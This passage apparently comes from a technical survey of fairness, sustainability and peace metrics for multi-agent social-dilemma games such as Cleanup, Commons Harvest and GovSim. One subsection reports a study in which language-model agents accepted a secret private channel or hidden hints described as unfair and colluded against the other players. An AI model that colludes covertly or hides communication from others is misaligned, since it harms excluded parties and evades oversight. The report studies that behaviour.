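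The repaired index has a serious flaw, however. *Decomposition and Normalization of Absolute Differences* (Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi, 2017) shows that it can rise after transfers from richer to poorer members, which the ordinary Gini coefficient never does while the total is positive. In the earlier example, the returns were 60, 20 and −50. If the middle agent gives the poorest agent 20 points and the richest gives it 30, the returns become 30, 0 and 0. Every gap has shrunk, but the repaired equality score falls from 0.44 to 0.33 because the sum of absolute returns has shrunk proportionally more than the gaps, from 130 to 30. The original score at least moves in the right direction, from −1.44 to 0.33. In an experiment on fines, the repaired score could therefore make a method that stopped agents from falling into debt appear to make the group less equal.

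The repaired score also treats gains and losses alike. It is the same whether one agent takes all the gains and the rest get zero, or one agent bears all the losses. Abián and colleagues partly make up for this by also reporting the share of agents with a negative payoff.

### Other repairs

De Battisti and colleagues describe two simpler practices, counting negative values as zero and leaving out the members who have them. Both discard the losses that caused the problem. In the 2014 data, replacing negative values with zero kept only 60% of the sum of all gaps, and dropping them kept 54%. They advise dropping negative values when they make up less than 1% of the data, setting them to zero between 1% and 5%, and otherwise dividing by the sum of absolute values. In a group of twelve agents, a single agent below zero makes up 8% of the data, so neither shortcut is suitable for the groups in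 these games.

Adding the same amount to every return can also remove negative values, but the score then depends on the amount. For three agents with returns of 60, 20 and −50, adding 100 points to each gives an equality score of 0.78, while adding 1,000 gives 0.98. Raising the lowest return to exactly zero avoids an arbitrary number, but the shift then differs between groups, and any two-agent group with unequal returns scores 0.5, however small the gap. A fixed shift would make sense in a game with a known worst return. Games with fining beams have no such limit in practice, since one agent can be hit repeatedly.

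The table applies these repairs to three outcomes, with N in the denominator throughout.

| Version | Escape Room: 10, 10, −1, −1, −1 | 60, 20, −50 | 20, 10, −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.22 | −1.44 | 3.33 |
| Sum of absolute returns | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Negative returns set to zero | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Negative returns left out | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Poorest agent shifted to zero | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

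Leaving out the agents with negative returns gives Escape Room a perfect equality score, because the only agents left are the two that benefited from the other three.

Economists have also tried a more elaborate correction, which *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* uses for a game whose players can end up with negative wealth. When some members have losses, the Lorenz curve starts out below zero. The correction adds the area between this part of the curve and the horizontal axis to the denominator, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. But De Battisti and colleagues list five quite different distributions that all receive the maximum of 1. In one, five members lose 2 each and the sixth gains 30; in another, one member loses 10, four have zero and the sixth gains 30.

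The average gap in points is not divided by the total return, so it works for any total, including zero. It is 73 for the agents with 60, 20 and −50 and 47 for those with 20, 10 and −50. But it depends on the scale of the rewards, so it loses the main advantage of the Gini coefficient. Returns of 1 and 0 have the same gap as returns of 100 and 99, and doubling everyone's harvest also doubles the average gap. For small groups with negative returns, it is safest to list the returns from richest to poorest, with the average gap as a summary and the repaired score where a number between 0 and 1 is necessary.

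### Different groups, same score

Two groups can have the same total and the same equality score but still differ in important ways. For example, four agents in one group might earn 0, 40, 40 and 40, while four in another earn 20, 20, 20 and 60. Both groups earn 120 in total, and in each, three pairs of agents have a gap of 40 and the other three have none, so both have an equality score of 0.75. But in the first group one agent earns nothing, perhaps because it did all the cleaning, while in the second everyone earns something and one agent earns three times as much as each of the others.

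The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, doesn't separate these groups either, since it is 0.58 for both. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) shows how closely it is related to the Gini coefficient. Both start from the gaps between pairs relative to the mean, but the coefficient of variation squares them, which gives large gaps more weight. The coefficient of variation allows negative values and requires only that the mean is not zero. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean gives 4.55 for the agents with 60, 20 and −50 and 4.64 for those with 20, 10 and −50, so it treats the two groups similarly. But it has no fixed upper limit, and it still becomes very large as the mean approaches zero.

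Generalised entropy indices have a parameter that sets which part of the distribution counts most. One of them, the Theil index, averages (R/m) × ln(R/m) over the agents, where m is the mean return and an agent with zero contributes zero. It is 0.29 for the group with 0, 40, 40 and 40 and 0.14 for the other group, and the higher value reflects the agent that was left out. These indices can also split inequality exactly into a part between subgroups, such as cleaners and harvesters, and a part within them, which the Gini coefficient generally can't do. However, the Theil index uses logarithms and is undefined if any return is negative, which rules it out for many of these games.

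The Gini coefficient is insensitive to the poorest agents because the effect of a transfer depends on the agents' ranks, not their earnings. If five agents earn 0, 10, 200, 300 and 400, moving one point from the richest to the second richest improves the equality score as much as moving one point from the agent with 10 to the agent with nothing. In a real example, the seven-agent Cleanup groups of Mohamed and colleagues, two agents earned nothing. The equality score of the groups' average returns is 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 that a group would get if the other five agents had split everything equally.

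## Equality of what, between whom and over what period

The equality formula accepts any list of numbers with one entry per agent. Researchers usually enter each agent's return from a single episode. They could also enter its average return over many episodes, the time it spent cleaning, or its return relative to the most it could have earned. The same group can look very unequal by one of these measures and perfectly equal by another.

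### One episode or many

In five-agent Escape Room, the best possible returns of 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1 have an equality score of 0.22. Suppose the agents rotate, so that in every five episodes each agent goes to the door twice and pulls the lever three times. Each agent earns 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17 points, or 3.4 per episode. The average of the five episodes' equality scores is still 0.22, but the equality score computed from the agents' average returns is 1.

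The results differ because averaging the returns first lets an agent's good and bad episodes cancel out. For any two agents, the gap between their average returns is at most the average size of their gap in each episode, and it is smaller if they take turns being ahead. So when the group earns the same positive total in every episode, the equality score of the average returns is never lower than the average of the episode scores. The two scores are equal only if no pair of agents ever changes order, so a large difference between them suggests turn-taking. Economists measure income mobility in the same way, by comparing inequality in single-year incomes with inequality in incomes over many years.

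This rule can fail when the totals vary. Suppose two agents earn 100 and 0 in one episode and 1 each in the next. The episode scores are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, but the summed returns are 101 and 1, which score 0.51. The plain average gives the episode with 2 points as much weight as the one with 100. Weighting each episode's score by its total return corrects this.

The 2017 equality formula from Perolat and colleagues does not specify whether to calculate equality for each episode and then average, or to add up returns across episodes first. Their formulas for total return, sustainability and peace do specify an average over episodes. *OpenSocialJax*, where a team replays the same map for five trials, calculates the Gini coefficient for each trial and then averages the results. Other researchers add up the returns first, so a paper needs to state the order.

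When roles are assigned by chance, even a fair rotation can take many episodes to produce a high equality score. If a lottery picks the two agents that go to the door in each episode of Escape Room, all five agents have identical prospects, yet the expected equality score of their average returns is about 0.75 after 10 episodes and 0.92 after 100. A long-run score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many episodes it covers.

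Averages over seeds need more care, because each seed trains a new group. Suppose that in each of ten trained groups, one agent, determined by chance, takes every apple. If a researcher averages the returns of "agent 1" across groups, then those of "agent 2", and so on, the averages can look fairly equal even though one agent took everything in each group. Computing the long-run score within each seed and then averaging the scores is safer, as is ranking the agents by return within each seed before averaging.

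The period that matters depends on whether an agent can wait. The long-run score is reasonable if points stand for money that an agent can save, but if they stand for food or medicine, a good episode later may not make up for a bad one now.

### Early leads on walled maps

Long-run equality requires agents to change places, and they don't always do so. Perolat and colleagues built four maps of Commons Harvest, each with four regions of apples, and trained twelve equally able agents on each map. On the basic map, walls surround each region and leave a single entrance, so an agent with a time-out beam can keep the others out. The second has the same kind of walls, but the apples in one corner region are closer together and so grow back faster. The third has two extra entrances per region, and the fourth has no interior walls. Returns were less equal on the maps where agents could more easily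 exclude one another.

To find out whether the same agent kept earning the most, the researchers picked the agent with the highest earnings over the first 1,000 episodes of training on each map and tracked its return from then on. On the basic single-entrance map, the first agent to learn how to hold a region kept a large share of the rewards for a long time but eventually lost its lead. On the map with the richer corner, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

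An agent chosen for its early success will look good in the first 1,000 episodes, so only its later returns are evidence. The researchers followed one agent per map, which shows that both patterns occur but not how often. An equality score from one episode may not distinguish these patterns. While the first agent was ahead on both single-entrance maps, the score could have been the same on each, even though the lead lasted on only one. Averaging returns over all of training would not solve the problem, because the average would include a lead that no longer existed. A plot of each agent's return over training separates the two cases.

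### A secret channel in Cleanup

Scores over many episodes also depend on when something changes. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), four small language models played 20 games of a text version of Cleanup, each lasting 30 steps. Agents could zap a neighbour to freeze it for five steps. In some runs, the researchers offered an agent a secret tool that it could share with one partner, and told it that the tool was unfair to the other players. The tool was either a private message channel, available from game 5, or a set of strategic hints, available from game 10. The agents accepted both tools.

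Zeng and Rudzicz applied the equality formula to each agent's cumulative score over all 20 games. Equality was 0.937 without a tool, 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the hints. It would have been 0.50 if two agents had split everything equally and the other two had got nothing. The table shows the average score per game for each pair of agents.

| Tool | Allies before | Allies after | Others before | Others after | Cumulative equality |
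|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, from game 5 | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 | 0.670 |
| Hints, from game 10 | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 | 0.786 |

The allies gained little or nothing. Equality fell because the other two agents lost almost all their return, probably because they were frozen for much of each game. They also nearly stopped cleaning and zapping, which fits this explanation. The group's total return per game halved with the channel, which the equality score alone would not show.

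The schedule can explain why the channel appears to have done more damage than the hints. If both members of each pair earned the same, the games after the tool started would score about 0.55 with the channel and 0.51 with the hints. The cumulative score is still higher for the hints because those runs included nine ordinary games, while the channel runs included only four. If the hints had started at game 5, with the same averages before and after, their cumulative score would have been about 0.66, close to the channel's.

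Zeng and Rudzicz report two checks on the ranking. One replaces the equality score with the Gini coefficient, which is one minus that score, so it could not have given a different order. The other calculates the Gini coefficient of each game and then averages over games. This could have shown that the games without a tool were just as unequal, with different agents losing each time. Instead it gave the same order, which supports the finding that both tools reduced equality. But this average also includes the games before the tools started, so it doesn't correct for the schedule. With only three runs per condition, the before-and-after averages are more useful evidence.

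### Equal apples, unequal work

In the original Cleanup, two agents that each eat 100 apples have equal returns even if only one of them cleans the river. Cleaning takes time but does not deduct points, so the returns do not reflect that work.

Wei and colleagues therefore apply the same index to labour:

M = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the number of steps in which agent i uses the cleaning beam. M is 0 if one agent does all the cleaning and 1 if everyone does the same amount. Lᵢ is never negative, so M avoids the worst problems of the equality score, but it is undefined if nobody cleans.

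In two-agent Cleanup, inequity-averse learners averaged 0.60 on equality of reward but only 0.22 on equality of labour. These scores mean that the poorer agent got about 30% of the reward and the less active cleaner did about 11% of the cleaning. Wei and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion narrowed the reward gap mainly by leading the free-rider to leave some apples for its partner rather than to clean. The labour score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.36 over ten runs, and both agents cleaned regularly in only two of those runs.

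*OpenSocialJax* uses the effective number of cleaners, defined as

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the group's cleaning. If k agents split the work equally and the rest do none, the result is k. Suppose five agents do 50%, 30%, 20%, 0% and 0% of the cleaning. The squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38 = 2.6. Three agents clean, but so unevenly that the work is about as concentrated as it would be among two or three equal cleaners. Economists use the same formula to measure how many firms effectively share a market. It also equals N / (1 + V²), where V is the coefficient of variation of the agents' labour.

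The effective number is easier to picture than M, and it does not change when idle agents join. If five more agents arrived and did no cleaning, the effective number would stay at 2.6, while an equality index with N in the denominator would fall from 0.48 to 0.24. The effective number is therefore better for measuring how many agents maintain the river, and the equality index is better for measuring whether everyone contributes.

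Neither measure depends on how much cleaning the group does. In nearly every team of five identical language models in *OpenSocialJax*, the effective number fell over the five trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning and returns high, so the fall probably reflects specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks more like free-riding. The effective number also depends on the period chosen. If a different agent did all the cleaning in each of the five trials, it would be 1 in every trial but could be 5 for the whole episode.

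The definition of work matters as well. Wei and colleagues count the steps in which an agent fires the cleaning beam, which gives credit for shots that miss. *OpenSocialJax* counts the waste tiles an agent clears. In that game, agents have to lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it, so an agent that specialised in the earlier stages would get no credit. Neither count includes the time an agent spends walking to the river.

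Reporting equality of reward and equality of labour side by side is an improvement, but the two numbers don't show whether the agents that work more also earn more. Suppose three agents do 60, 30 and 10 units of cleaning. They could earn 60, 30 and 10 points respectively, or 10, 30 and 60, so that the hardest worker earns least. The equality scores for reward and labour are the same in both cases. A plot of each agent's return against its labour would show the difference. In versions of Cleanup that deduct a point for each use of the cleaning beam, the returns already account for part of the effort of working, so comparing them with labour would count that part twice.

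### Agents that are not alike

Unequal returns can result from different opportunities as well as from different behavior or luck. In one experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only one of twelve agents could use the time-out beam. That agent learned to defend a small territory and harvest it sustainably, and it earned more than the others, which depleted the rest of the map.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, argue that methods such as inequity aversion go wrong in these situations because they treat every difference in reward as a difference in cooperation. Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the rewards are years in prison with a minus sign. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence. To compare the prisoners, Demir and colleagues rescale each reward to the prisoner's own range:

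rescaled reward = (reward − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The range is −3 to 0 for the first prisoner and −8 to −5 for the second.

| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

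If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, the defector still gets the longer sentence, so the raw rewards make the exploited prisoner look better off. The second prisoner is 5 points behind when both cooperate but only 2 behind when it alone defects, so a penalty for being behind would give it an incentive to defect. After rescaling, the gap is 0 when both cooperate, and defection widens it.

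To test the idea in longer games, Demir and colleagues used a ten-agent Commons Harvest with a time-out beam. An apple was worth 0.5 points to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. If all ten ate the same number of apples, the equality score would be 0.75. A perfect score would require the low-reward agents to eat three times as many apples as the high-reward agents. For a fixed harvest of 1,000 apples, switching from equal apples to equal returns would also lower the group's total from 1,000 points to 750, because more of the apples would go to the low-reward agents.

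Under standard inequity aversion, which is meant to reduce inequality, the low-reward half of the group stopped moving altogether, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty the low-reward agents received for falling behind. A likely explanation is that almost nothing they did could close the gap, so the penalty far outweighed the half point they earned from an apple.

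The researchers also tested social value orientation, a related preference that compares an agent's recent reward with the average of the others. The comparison is an angle, the arctangent of the others' average divided by the agent's own reward, and the agent is penalised for deviating from a target angle. At a target of 45 degrees, the agent prefers to earn as much as the others' average. Low-reward and high-reward agents hit others equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent also narrows the gap.

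Their own version of both methods changes three things:

- It rescales each agent's recent reward to the range that the agent has experienced so far.
- It gives agents with more influence on the game a larger penalty.
- It lets agents estimate one another's success from those they can see and from estimates that these pass on, so that they don't need constant access to everyone's rewards.

With these changes, both types of agent harvested actively, and the difference in time spent out of the game disappeared under social value orientation. In Coins, a two-player game where players lose points when the other player takes their coins, agents with unequal rewards learned to take only their own coins, and did so faster than under standard inequity aversion.

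These results come from ten runs per setting and support the complaint about raw comparisons quite well. They are weaker evidence for rescaling, because the main comparisons test all three changes at once. In another version of Commons Harvest, every apple was worth 1 point but half the agents had a wider beam. The new method again removed the gap between the two types of agent. But the two types' reward ranges did not clearly differ in that game, so the unequal penalties or the local estimates may have contributed more than the rescaling.

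### Should each agent be its own yardstick?

Using an agent's own range is most justified when the ranges reflect arbitrary units or when the aim is to detect cooperation. If one robot earns a point per parcel and another a point per pallet, aiming for equal points would make little sense. In the prison example, the rescaled rewards correctly show who exploited whom. Demir and colleagues compare raw equality to a tax that takes the same amount from everyone and so burdens the lowest earners most.

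But rescaling can also hide a lasting disadvantage. When both prisoners cooperate, one serves one year and the other serves six, yet their rescaled rewards are identical despite the five extra years. This might be acceptable if the extra years were for a previous conviction, but the calculation would be the same if the second prisoner had received them for no reason. Similarly, an agent that gets 0.5 points per apple would count as equal to one that gets 1.5, however long the difference lasted.

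The problem is worse when the range comes from experience. Suppose an agent has always been shut out of the richest region of a walled map, and its recent reward has always been between 0 and 2. When it reaches 2, its rescaled reward is the maximum, 1. An agent inside the region, with a range from 0 to 20, has a rescaled reward of 0.75 when it reaches 15. The richer agent now appears worse off, and inequity aversion would penalise it for having a lower rescaled reward than the agent it excluded. The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to judging welfare by satisfaction, since people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to expect very little.

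A range based on what an agent could earn with full access to the map would avoid this mistake, because excluding the agent would then lower its rescaled reward. It would still hide the difference between 0.5 and 1.5 points per apple. Whether that difference is unfair depends on what the points represent, which rescaling cannot determine. Demir and colleagues report results separately for each type of agent. Reporting raw returns this way keeps the disadvantage visible even if the agents learn from rescaled rewards.

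## Sustainability: when the resource is collected

Total return and equality depend on how much agents earn, not on when they earn it. The sustainability score depends only on timing. Perolat and colleagues define it as

S = E[(1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ]

where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward and E takes the average over episodes. Suppose one agent eats apples at steps 100, 200 and 300, a second at steps 400 and 600, and a third at step 800. Their average times are 200, 500 and 800, so the group's score is 500.

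The metric counts every step with a reward above zero equally, whatever the reward's size, and ignores steps with a negative reward. If an agent eats an apple in the same step as a fining beam takes 50 points from it, its reward for that step is −49 and the apple doesn't count.

### Reading the scale

A group that collects steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500. If it collects steadily but runs out of apples by step 300, it scores about 150. In the collapse that Perolat and colleagues observed, the apples were gone by about step 500 of a 1,100-step episode. Steady collection up to that point would give a score of 250, compared with 550 for a full episode. The actual score was probably lower, since the agents harvested fastest while apples were plentiful.

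The score depends on episode length, so 500 means steady collection in a 1,000-step episode but early depletion in a 2,000-step one. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* avoids this by expressing collection time as a proportion of the episode, so steady collection scores 0.5 at any length.

A score above the halfway point means that the group collected more in the second half than in the first. A sparse orchard may have filled up, or the agents may have been slow to start. There is no general reason to prefer a score of 600 to one of 500.

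### What the score misses

If a group collects only ten apples, all in the last ten steps of a 1,000-step episode, its sustainability score is about 995. That is nearly the highest possible score, even though the group earned almost nothing.

Gallego's results for Gathering show a milder form of the same problem. The table includes a simple learning program and the hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple.

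| Program | Sustainability | Total return per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 508 | 0.77 |
| Nearest apple | 490 | 1.29 |
| Best programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 503 | 4.59 |

The weakest program has the highest sustainability score, although the best program earns six times as much. The difference between scores of 508 and 503 is probably meaningless. The simple learner collected about 77 apples per agent, and if these came at random times, chance would typically move a single episode's score by about 10.

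Agents can't exhaust the apples in Gathering, so a low score can't mean that the resource is gone. Any group that collects steadily will score about 500. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts averaged 299, so their agents collected less as the episode went on, perhaps because they got stuck or started fighting. The formula doesn't count the apples that remain, so the mention of preserved resources in Gallego's prompt doesn't match what the score measures.

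An agent that collects nothing, such as a full-time cleaner or an idle agent, has no average collection time. Researchers can leave such agents out or count their time as zero. If five of seven agents collect steadily and two collect nothing, the score is 500 with the first method and 357 with the second. The published formula doesn't specify how to handle this case, so a paper should state which method it uses.

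Each agent also counts equally, however little it collects. Suppose one agent eats 90 apples spread evenly over the episode and another eats a single apple at step 10. Their average times are 500 and 10, so the score is 255, even though almost the whole harvest was steady. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* averages over apples instead of agents, which would give 495. An average over apples is also defined as long as at least one agent collects an apple.

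Loose descriptions make these versions easy to confuse. Perolat and colleagues describe their score as the average time at which rewards are collected, but this description fits an average over apples better than it fits their formula. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes it as the average number of time steps at which apples are collected. Taken literally, this is a count, so an agent that ate apples in 40 different steps would score 40 no matter when those steps occurred.

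Groups with different patterns of collection can have the same average, even when it is computed correctly. A group that collects only in the first and last 100 steps scores 500, just like a steady one. Wei and colleagues instead plot the group's reward over one Commons Harvest episode. The line was almost straight for their agents, trained to be both altruistic and fair, while rewards tailed off for selfish and inequity-averse learners. The slope also shows how fast the group earns, which distinguishes a productive group from one that collects steadily but very slowly.

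A high score also does not show that agents chose to hold back. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the score recovered as agents removed one another with the beam, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in this game to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint.

### Apples left on the map

Guo and colleagues measured the resource more directly, by counting the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. They compared selfish learners, agents with a common reward, and altruistic agents, which preferred rewards to go to others (a social value orientation with a target angle of 90 degrees).

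| Layout | Apples left: selfish | Apples left: common reward | Apples left: altruistic | Return: selfish | Return: common reward | Return: altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 0.9 | 23.7 | 37.7 | 67 | 420 | 255 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 1.7 | 17.6 | 22.7 | 71 | 338 | 310 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 1.4 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 69 | 342 | 234 |

The selfish groups are easy to identify from the count because they left almost no apples. But more apples on the map did not mean a better outcome. The altruistic groups left the most apples in every layout and earned less than the groups with a common reward. In the open field, they left 59% more apples and earned 39% less. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and that in extreme cases nobody picks any. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the agents were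 holding back in this way or were just poor at harvesting.

Restraint eventually stops being beneficial because of the regrowth rule. In this version of the game, an empty spot has a 2.5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and 0% with none. In an isolated patch of five spots in the shape of a plus sign, all the spots are close enough to count as neighbours.

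| Apples left in the patch | Empty spots | Expected new apples per 1,000 steps at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The patch is most productive if the agents keep three apples on it. Leaving a fourth halves the yield, because the extra apple takes up a spot where a new one could grow and doesn't speed up regrowth. If nobody harvests the patch, it produces nothing.

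Apples left at the final step are worthless to the agents because the map then resets, so the ideal group would maintain the orchard for most of the episode and strip it at the end. Counting the remaining apples only at the last step would make that group look as destructive as a selfish one. Averaging the count over the whole episode avoids this problem. The count still doesn't show where the apples are, and 20 apples in dense patches regrow much faster than 20 isolated ones.

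### Shortfall below the most productive level

A measure of stock can avoid rewarding excess restraint if it counts only shortfalls. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, do this for a simulated energy reserve that four copies of a language model share. Each copy manages a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. The reserve replenishes itself by

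r × L × (1 − L/K)

per round, where L is its current level, K its capacity and r its regeneration rate. This is zero when the reserve is empty or full and highest at half capacity. The "reserve gap" is the average proportional shortfall below that level:

gap = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Mₜ − Lₜ) / Mₜ

where Mₜ is half the reserve's capacity in round t. With a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours, a reserve at 15 has a gap of 0.5 for that round, and any level from 30 to 60 has a gap of zero.

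The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in runs of 24 rounds. When the households' demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum regrowth, all three models kept the average level at or above half capacity. When demand exceeded maximum regrowth by 10%, the average gap was between 0.13 and 0.36, depending on the model, and at 20% it was between 0.39 and 0.58. The groups could have avoided these gaps by switching off some flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. The researchers also calculated a single policy for all four households, which had a gap of zero in every condition.

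The gap can understate the harm from heavy use, because such use also reduces the reserve's capacity. If capacity falls from 60 to 40, the most productive level falls from 30 to 20, and the gap for a reserve at 15 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore report the loss of capacity alongside the gap.

### How long the resource lasts

*OpenSocialJax* measures orchard lifetime, the step at which the agents eat the last apple. Its Harvest trials last up to 400 steps, and none of the language-model teams it tested kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Lifetime is easy to understand, but a single overlooked apple can extend it. If a group eats 95 apples at a steady pace in the first 100 steps and the last five between then and step 380, its orchard lifetime is 380, although it eats the average apple at about step 60. All groups that keep the orchard alive to the end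 of the trial tie, including those that never harvest.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that uses a similar measure. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Two other scenarios, about grazing and pollution, use the same mathematics. A run lasts at most 12 months.

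Survival time is the number of months before the collapse, and survival rate is the proportion of runs that last all 12. Piatti and colleagues also define a sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that lets the stock return to its current level. Since the fish double, this is half the stock, or 50 tons when the lake is full. Efficiency is the total catch divided by 12 × 50 = 600 tons, with a maximum of 100%. Over-use is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the threshold.

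The printed over-use formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. Five agents that take 20 tons each would empty the lake in a month without any of them exceeding the 50-ton threshold. The table compares this version with one that uses a fifth of the threshold, assuming that the agents always divide the catch equally.

| Group's catch | Survival (months) | Total catch | Efficiency | Over-use as printed | Over-use against an equal share |
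|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tons every month | 12 | 600 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 tons every month | 12 | 120 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 tons once, then 10 a month | 12 | 200 | 33% | 0% | 8% |
| 100 tons in the first month | 1 | 100 | 17% | 0% | 100% |

The published figures don't fit the printed formula either. Groups of Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku all emptied the lake (or its equivalent) in the first month. Only one agent can take more than half of a stock, so over-use could be at most one in five, or 20%, but Piatti and colleagues report 36% to 39%. The code may count what agents asked for rather than what they received.

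The table also shows why survival should be reported with a measure of output. The group that catches 10 tons a month survives for the whole run but ends up with only 20 tons more than the group that destroys the lake immediately. The third group depletes the lake once and then keeps it at a fifth of its capacity. Its catches never exceed the threshold again, because the threshold has shrunk with the stock.

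*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between survival and output in tests of different ways to prompt GovSim agents that couldn't communicate. In the grazing scenario, one method preserved the pasture for 72% of the run on average and another for 50%, but their total gains were nearly the same, at 254 and 257. Agents using the first method kept the pasture alive longer by using it less intensively, but were no better off by the end of the run. They may have left a healthier pasture behind, which would matter if the game continued.

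Combining the measures doesn't necessarily solve this. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports five GovSim measures and a composite that gives most weight to survival time, survival rate and low over-use. Cautious groups tend to score well on all three, and none falls when a group harvests too little.

Some researchers also measure whether the agents survive. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), survival time ends when the resource collapses or when the first agent starves, so a group can't score well by preserving the fish while a member starves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests agents that write and vote on their own fishing rules. These rules raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when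 fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five agents and no amount of restraint could save both the fish and the whole group.

The measures differ in the records they require and the games they suit.

| Measure | Required records | Suitable games |
|---|---|---|
| Average collection time | Time of each positive reward | Games where overharvesting stops regrowth, such as Commons Harvest |
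| Apples left | Full map, preferably at every step | Commons Harvest |
| Orchard lifetime | Step at which the last apple disappears | Games where the resource can disappear for good |
| Survival time and rate | Stock in each round and a collapse level | GovSim and similar games with one shared stock |
| Over-use | Stock, regrowth rule and each agent's harvest | Games where agents choose an amount to take |
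| Reserve gap | Stock in each round and its most productive level | Games with one shared stock and a known regrowth curve |

Average collection time requires the least information, since a researcher can calculate it from the reward record alone. This is probably one reason it remains in use.

### Why Cleanup is different

Apple growth in Cleanup depends on how clean the river is, not on how many apples the agents leave, so collection time mainly reflects when the agents clean. In the original version, a group that gets apples growing by step 50 and then harvests steadily has a sustainability score of about 525. A group that waits until step 600 scores about 800, even though it has less than half as long to harvest.

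In the original version, a group that never cleans has no score because it never collects an apple. In Gallego's version, the hand-written program that never cleans scored 16. Its ten agents collected about 100 apples in total, nearly all at the start, and then the supply stopped. Gallego interprets low scores as a sign of too little cleaning. This makes sense when apples are available at the start, but in the original version too little cleaning could also delay the harvest and raise the score.

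The state of the river is a better guide. Guo and colleagues count the water tiles that agents clean, and found about 9 for selfish learners and 110 for agents with a common reward. But more cleaning isn't always better here either. Agents that valued others' rewards half as much as their own cleaned slightly fewer tiles (107) than those with a common reward, yet earned far more. Once pollution is below a certain level, apples grow at their maximum rate and further cleaning only takes time away from harvesting. Tracking the polluted share of the river over the episode would show whether a group had reached that level.

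Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran into a related problem when they added a scenario to GovSim in which agents share a house and have to remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. The scenario had the same mathematical structure as the fishing one, but the stock was harmful. They had to replace total gain with total loss and invert the efficiency measure, because a large remaining stock now meant failure.

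## Peace: time lost to tagging

The peace score measures how long the time-out beam keeps agents out of the game. Perolat and colleagues define it as

P = E[NT − Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢₜ] / T

where Iᵢₜ is 1 if agent i is sitting out a time-out at step t and 0 otherwise. Together, N agents have NT agent-steps in an episode. The formula subtracts the agent-steps spent in time-out and divides by T, so for a single episode the score is N minus the time lost divided by T.

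Suppose ten agents play for 1,000 steps and the beam hits 40 times, removing its target for 25 steps each time. The group loses 40 × 25 = 1,000 agent-steps, so the peace score is 10 − 1,000/1,000 = 9, which means that nine agents were in play on average. Perolat and colleagues describe the score as an average number of "untagged agent steps", but the formula gives a number of agents.

### What the score counts

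The score measures lost time, not hostile acts. Each of the five episodes in the table has ten agents, 1,000 steps and 40 hits, or four hits per agent.

| Episode | Shots fired | Hits | Peace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate fire, 25-step time-outs | 50 | 40 | 9 |
| Wild fire, 25-step time-outs | 1,000 | 40 | 9 |
| Accurate fire, 12-step time-outs | 50 | 40 | 9.52 |
| Accurate fire, 50-step time-outs | 50 | 40 | 8 |
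| Accurate fire, fining beam | 50 | 40 | 10 |

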